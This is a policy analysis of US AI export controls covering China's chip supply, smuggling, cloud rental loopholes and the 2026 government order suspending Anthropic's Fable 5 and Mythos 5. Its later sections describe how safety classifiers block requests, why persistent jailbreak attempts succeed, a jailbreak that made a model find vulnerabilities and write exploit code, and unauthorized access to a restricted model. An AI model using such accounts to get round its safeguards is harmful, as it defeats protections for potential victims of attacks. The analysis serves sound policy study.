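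A different method, based on customs records, gives a higher figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that about 10 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's total compute. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and got the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. Another estimated how much compute Chinese AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck. Either total is a little over half of what Google had at the end of 2025.

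The controls explain only part of this gap. American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres, so China's share would probably have shrunk somewhat even with free trade in chips. But Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. Demand from technology firms for the H200 remained strong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

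### Why Chinese output remains small

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, the totals are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Across the uncertainty range, the share is at most 6 percent.

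The main bottleneck in 2026 is memory. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production shows how little of it depends on Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
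| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of the chips would use Chinese HBM, and that estimate may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, so the company cannot rely on the stockpile for further growth.

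Chinese HBM production should expand quickly, but the weakness of Huawei's chips will then matter more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of HBM would raise this to only about 11 percent.

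China's chips are weaker largely because of the equipment controls. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine circuits in several passes with DUV machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage until 2030.

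Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of working dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of 910C dies (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with about 45 percent of 950 dies (400 square millimetres). This relationship probably explains why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

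Huawei competes best by linking many chips together. One of its systems joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. In September 2026, Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

These forecasts use Huawei to represent all Chinese chipmaking, so they understate China's output by leaving out rivals such as Cambricon. They also rely on rated performance, which probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are in practice because its software is less mature.

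### Training, running models and the lag

China has enough compute to train frontier models. Even a run on 100,000 H100s would take under 4 percent of the 2.7 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk reports China has. But many companies share that compute, and each also needs chips for experiments and serving customers. The controls therefore restrict how many large runs Chinese developers can attempt and how much they can learn from failed ones.

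The type of chip also matters. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips for training delayed DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, but does not describe the evidence.

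The controls probably have a greater effect on running models for many users, because the need for chips grows with every customer. To answer a question, a model first processes the whole prompt, which takes mostly calculation. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory again. If a model has to read 40 gigabytes per token, a chip's maximum speed for a single user is

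tokens per second = memory bandwidth / 40 gigabytes

The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, so it could generate at most 40 tokens a second, compared with 100 for the 950DT and 200 for Nvidia's B300. Providers can serve many users at once by using each memory read for all of them, but bandwidth still limits how cheaply they can serve each user. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

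The H20 also shows why a threshold based mainly on calculation speed can work poorly. The chip calculated slowly enough to stay under the limit, but its fast memory made it well suited to generating answers. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek was still producing most of its tokens on Western hardware.

The controls' effect on the capability lag is much harder to estimate. They can be treated, roughly, as a price increase. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT, if the latter costs about $20,000. Under the waiting-time formula used earlier for training costs, a 3.4-fold price increase delays a developer with a fixed budget by about 7 months if costs fall eightfold a year, and by about 11 months if they fall fourfold. That is at least as long as the whole measured lag between American and Chinese models. The lag is most likely no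 longer than this because leading Chinese developers have avoided much of the price increase by using Nvidia chips, and have made up for some of the rest by learning from American models and published research. The calculation therefore suggests how much the controls could delay a developer that had only Chinese hardware, and does not measure the delay so far.

The evidence that the controls have had an effect is therefore strongest for how much AI China can run, weaker for training, and weakest for how far China lags behind. A government has more reason to value the controls if it worries about a rival running millions of AI agents at once than if it wants to keep China from gaining a specific dangerous ability.

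### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls will backfire. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they write software for those chips and keep depending on an American supplier. If they can't, their money and engineering effort go to Huawei and improve its products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

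Huawei's sales fit this argument. Its quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that the company expects $12 billion for 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to displace nearly all foreign ones. But market share doesn't show whether China has enough chips, because Chinese companies could supply 90 percent of the market while their customers got far less compute than they would have bought from Nvidia.

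Beijing also wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. In 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Its response to being offered the H200 is stronger evidence that it does not want to depend on foreign chips. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this stock had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

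Critics can answer that four years of controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers, and that it would have imported the chips in 2022. That is plausible but can't be tested. But if the distrust is now firmly established, relaxing the controls would do little to undo it.

The better reply to the critics is that Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and extra revenue cannot buy an EUV machine that ASML may not sell. Revenue can pay for research into domestic replacements, however, and forecasts differ on how soon that research will overcome the shortage. Futurum expects China to become independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and in advanced HBM in 2028, although it acknowledges that the lack of EUV still holds SMIC back. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030 and expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years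 until at least then. The two forecasts partly concern different things, because a country can stop needing foreign chips and still have much less compute than its rival.

Even if the critics are right about chips, their argument is no reason to relax the controls on equipment, since selling China better machines would help it become self-sufficient sooner. Selling China chips would give its developers more compute immediately but might slow Huawei's progress years later. As long as Huawei can't meet existing demand, the immediate gain to China is much more certain than the later loss. That could change around 2030, when Huawei plans to begin stacking layers of logic in its AI chips, a technique intended to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines.

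## How restricted chips and computing power still reach barred users

Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China. Smugglers bring some into China. Others stay in data centres abroad, where a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary owns them or an unrelated cloud company rents them out. Smuggling has been illegal under US rules from the start, but the law on subsidiaries was unclear for a year, and renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

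### Smuggling through intermediaries

Reselling a smuggled chip inside China breaks no Chinese law, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so sellers there can advertise fairly openly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The chips usually reach China through a company in a third country that looks like an ordinary customer. Some exist only on paper, while others are working cloud providers that send on part of what they buy.

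Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS ran a simulation many times, varying the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

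Epoch AI's later estimate, which blends two calculations, is 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total, not counting the compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

One estimate of chip smuggling to China, by Epoch AI, starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Public allegations cover about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, reaching a median estimate of 530,000. The estimate's weak point is the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

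The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who avoid these sellers, it gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but much of this work draws on the same source. Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS, and a ChinaTalk analyst who estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents also started from the CNAS figure. Customs records are more independent evidence. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries sometimes record goods in transit differently, but large-scale smuggling would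 produce such a gap.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found far smaller amounts in trade records, with 50 shipments worth $13.4 million going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted only records that named a restricted chip, so its total shows that the route exists but is a poor measure of how many chips move along it.

In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed most of them to China through brokers. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips, though the allegations were unproven when it published that estimate. Separately, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000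 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The whereabouts of the other 50,000 are not publicly known.

Together, these two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Large schemes are probably easier to detect, so undetected smuggling may be more scattered. If it is similarly concentrated, the US could stop much of it by watching a few very large buyers. CNAS recommends stricter checks on customers, rewards for whistleblowers, and a duty to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. The duty to notify would help most with front companies, because BIS could see where a chip was supposed to be after its first sale.

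### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to sell restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement into its own licensing system for the most powerful chips. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce that system. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence.

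BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It stated that the 2023 requirement had never stopped applying and that whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the parent company is headquartered. The guidance limits new purchases but did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had.

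The size of this leak is very uncertain. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) recounts that one anonymous source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter stating the requirement. If Nvidia followed that letter, most of the chips must have come from other sellers, such as server makers, or from other chip designers.

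The headquarters test works only if the exporter can find out who ultimately owns the buyer. C4ADS tried to trace Megaspeed's ownership and found a web of owners who may have ties to China. The test also doesn't cover a genuinely non-Chinese company that buys chips and rents them to Chinese customers.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the guidance left a related gap, because chip factories such as TSMC no longer had to check as carefully whether the advanced chips they made were for Chinese shell companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access partly addressed this by giving chip designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to pass the factories' checks.

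### Renting compute abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, all of which involve an item crossing a border or changing hands. Neither happens when a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia. The company sends code and data over the internet and gets back a trained model or a model's answers, while the chips stay with their owner. The law does not explicitly address such use, as the Office of Senator Dave McCormick explains in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

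The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items. It covers a foreign person's use of an item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not passed it. A separate House bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

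In November 2026 BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the export of chips to data centres rather than the rental of computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

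Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is roughly 750 H100s or 220 B300s. Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

A developer could try to stay under the BIS threshold by splitting its work among many small rentals. A run on 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 separate data centres, and training would slow down because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Smaller runs are easier to split. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports experts' view that if a developer can split a job among ten clusters, the threshold should be about a tenth of the run the government wants to catch. By that reasoning, the BIS threshold should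 catch runs on more than about 7,500 H100s. A much lower threshold would require cloud companies to monitor many more ordinary customers and compare activity across their accounts.

The rule's authority over chips that were already abroad is less certain. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Chips in American data centres, by contrast, may never have been exported. Tang and Tran suggest that the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer basis for regulating foreigners' use of those chips.

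Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are even rougher than those for smuggling. ChinaTalk's total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes rented compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally obtained or made about 1.2 million, and Epoch estimates that another 660,000 were smuggled. Subtracting both from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 900,000 for compute abroad, including chips that Chinese subsidiaries own. But ChinaTalk's 90 percent interval runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the remainder could be anything from almost nothing to about 3 million.

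The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that demand will probably move elsewhere. Tang and Tran warn that stricter limits on renting could increase smuggling and lead renters to providers outside American control. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them in foreign data centres.

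### Enforcement and location verification

BIS has little money to enforce these rules. CNAS put BIS's enforcement budget at about $55 million a year, which covers every kind of controlled American export. By comparison, Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. For fiscal year 2026 the White House requested $313 million for the whole agency, up from $191 million, and CNAS argues that the increase would largely pay for itself in fines.

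Politics as well as money can constrain enforcement, as the handling of Megaspeed shows. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police. Yet in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security also depends on other governments to let its agents in. Under the November rule it can penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

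Location verification could help a small agency decide where to look. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time *t* for the round trip limits the distance *d*:

d ≤ 200,000 km/s × t / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that server, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has copied its key. Timing the chip's responses to several servers narrows the area further.

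Tang and Tran describe early versions of location verification as accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not northern Vietnam from southern China. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, or it may only be broken or switched off. The method also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the test whether the customer renting it is Malaysian or Chinese, so location verification helps against smuggling but doesn't stop barred users from renting chips.

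Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in but cannot disable the chip. It appears to work only on Blackwell chips, so it can't help find the older H100s and H200s that made up most of the compute smuggled in 2024. CNAS proposes requiring foreign owners, as a condition of importing chips, to prove regularly that the chips are not in China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips. It has not become law, and ABC News still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate in mid-November 2026.

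### How much leakage a limit on training can tolerate

A large training run needs many chips working together under one developer, so the total number of leaked chips matters less than how many of them one developer can gather. A rough calculation is

largest run = s × (D + L)

where *D* is the compute that a country makes or buys legally, *L* is what leaks, and *s* is the share that one developer can put into a single run. Suppose *s* is 10 percent, and take the estimate of 1.2 million H100 equivalents for China's legal and domestic supply. Without any leaks, the largest possible run would use 120,000. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises that to about 186,000, and using ChinaTalk's total, which includes compute abroad, raises it to 280,000.

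On these figures, stopping every leak would cut the largest possible training run by more than half, but a run on 100,000 H100s would still be possible. If training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a developer could make up the difference in about six to nine months. This is an upper estimate of the delay, because it assumes a developer can use leaked chips as easily as legal ones. In practice, some smuggled chips are sold in lots of a few hundred, and gathering enough into one cluster would be slow and conspicuous.

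How much leakage is tolerable depends on what a control is meant to prevent. If the largest American runs grew to a million H100 equivalents, a Chinese developer with 10 percent of China's computing power could match them only if China had 10 million. Leaks could then grow to five times their estimated size without closing the gap. But if the aim is to keep China below a fixed 100,000, even perfect enforcement would fail, because China's legal and domestic supply is already enough to reach that level. Diverting 50,000 chips to one developer would also do more to make a large run possible than scattering them among hundreds of buyers, which is a good reason to spend a small enforcement budget on the largest intermediaries.

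## Limiting who may use a model its developer runs

An actor without chips can still use a frontier model by opening an account with the company that runs it, so the company is a useful place to apply controls.

### Accounts, filters and monitoring

The developer first decides who gets an account. Ordinary sign-up is a weak barrier. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that it takes an email address, an IP address and a registration form, and that anyone can hide their location with a commercial VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. Excluding a region therefore mostly stops people who make little effort to get in. A developer can check users much more thoroughly if it admits only organisations that apply and prove who they are, but then it can serve far fewer customers.

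According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers one model in two versions. It sells Fable 5.2 to the public, with safeguards that block or limit the model's work in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic vets their organisations before giving them access.

The safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Many requests are hard to judge because a defender trying to fix a flaw in a program and an attacker trying to exploit it both have to find it first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5, which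 came out in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

A wide margin burdens legitimate users because they vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Even a 99 percent block rate may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Developers also monitor accounts, because dozens of blocked requests from one customer are easy to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

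Some jailbreaks are much worse than others. A minor one only gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks. It aims to ensure that those that take little effort to find unlock very little, and that universal ones are very hard to find.

### Project Glasswing

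In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The programme was an attempt to use the adaptation window by letting defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

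The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 2 the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

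Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but the programme's 200 partners were at most 0.2 percent of that number. It also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The programme helps far more people than its members, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs the update. But by June, Anthropic said the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and early access to a model speeds up only some of that work.

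Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the restricted model on the day it was announced. One of them was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. The group apparently did not copy the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out, but they had reportedly been using it for two weeks by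 the time the story broke.

### How export law can reach a model

American export law covers goods and "technology", which includes information that a company shares electronically. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might try to control in a hosted model: its weights, its answers, or any use of it.

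Export control law fits model weights best. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. It exempted open-weight models because, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain a file once it is published. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation".

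A control on weights would hardly affect ordinary users, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, but it would affect the developer's staff through the "deemed export" rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code inside the United States to someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An AI company in San Francisco that gave controlled weights to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa would legally be exporting them to India.

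BIS can also impose a control on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

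### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards it now considered strong enough, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

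Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive passed this information to officials, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but its older models stayed available.

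The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

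Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the order a misunderstanding. In its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who had seen Amazon's work also regarded it as defensive research and not a jailbreak.

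The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had admitted about 50 more, but took several days to name them, and the administration began to consider export controls. One of these was a South Korean telecom company with suspected links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House had that company's access revoked days before the order. On this account, the dispute was partly about who chooses the approved users.

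Some observers saw a political motive instead. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company tried to keep its models from being used in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the concern.

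### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but the law also requires consultation between agencies and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed this process. The other provision lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, required a licence for foreigners from every country, including people with no link to those services.

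It is also doubtful that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or code.

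The government could reply that ordinary use of a model is a controlled release because users can extract the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review points to a contrary precedent in the deemed-export rule, which excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make ordinary use one either.

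A better argument might be that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so, as Rozenshtein suggests, an answer that helps someone build controlled hacking software could qualify. This would justify controlling such answers, but it gives much less support to an order that barred foreigners from using Fable for any purpose, including writing a cover letter.

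No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, could give BIS clearer authority. The bill mainly concerns renting chips, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it could also affect how BIS interprets its power over remote access to AI models.

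### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), also cleared those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide. Mythos 5 returned at first only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic continued talks with the government about access for its other partners.

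By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passes these to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

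Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. A jailbreak scores higher if it helps an attacker much more than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The scale could therefore have given both sides a better basis for their argument in June, although they would still have had to agree on who does the scoring.

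The government soon influenced OpenAI as well. On June 26, at the government's request and without an export control order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor describes Lutnick's letter of the same day as the start of a regime in which Washington controls the release of frontier models. If so, the regime began without a published standard for which abilities justify a restriction.

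### Whom the order kept out

The order was extremely effective at cutting off access. Lutnick stopped all ordinary use of two models in one evening, whereas smugglers were still getting chips into China years after the first chip controls. It is much less clear whether the order kept anything useful from an attacker.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government could apply. The incremental-risk test is whether a model lets an adversary do something it couldn't already do with other tools. If Anthropic's results are correct, the order achieved very little by that test, because attackers could have used Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick's letter did not cover. The capability-based test is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. The argument for this second test is that no government can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof of extra risk may mean acting too late. That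 argument is weaker for a hosted model than for published weights, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model, although doing so can't undo what users have already learned or copied.

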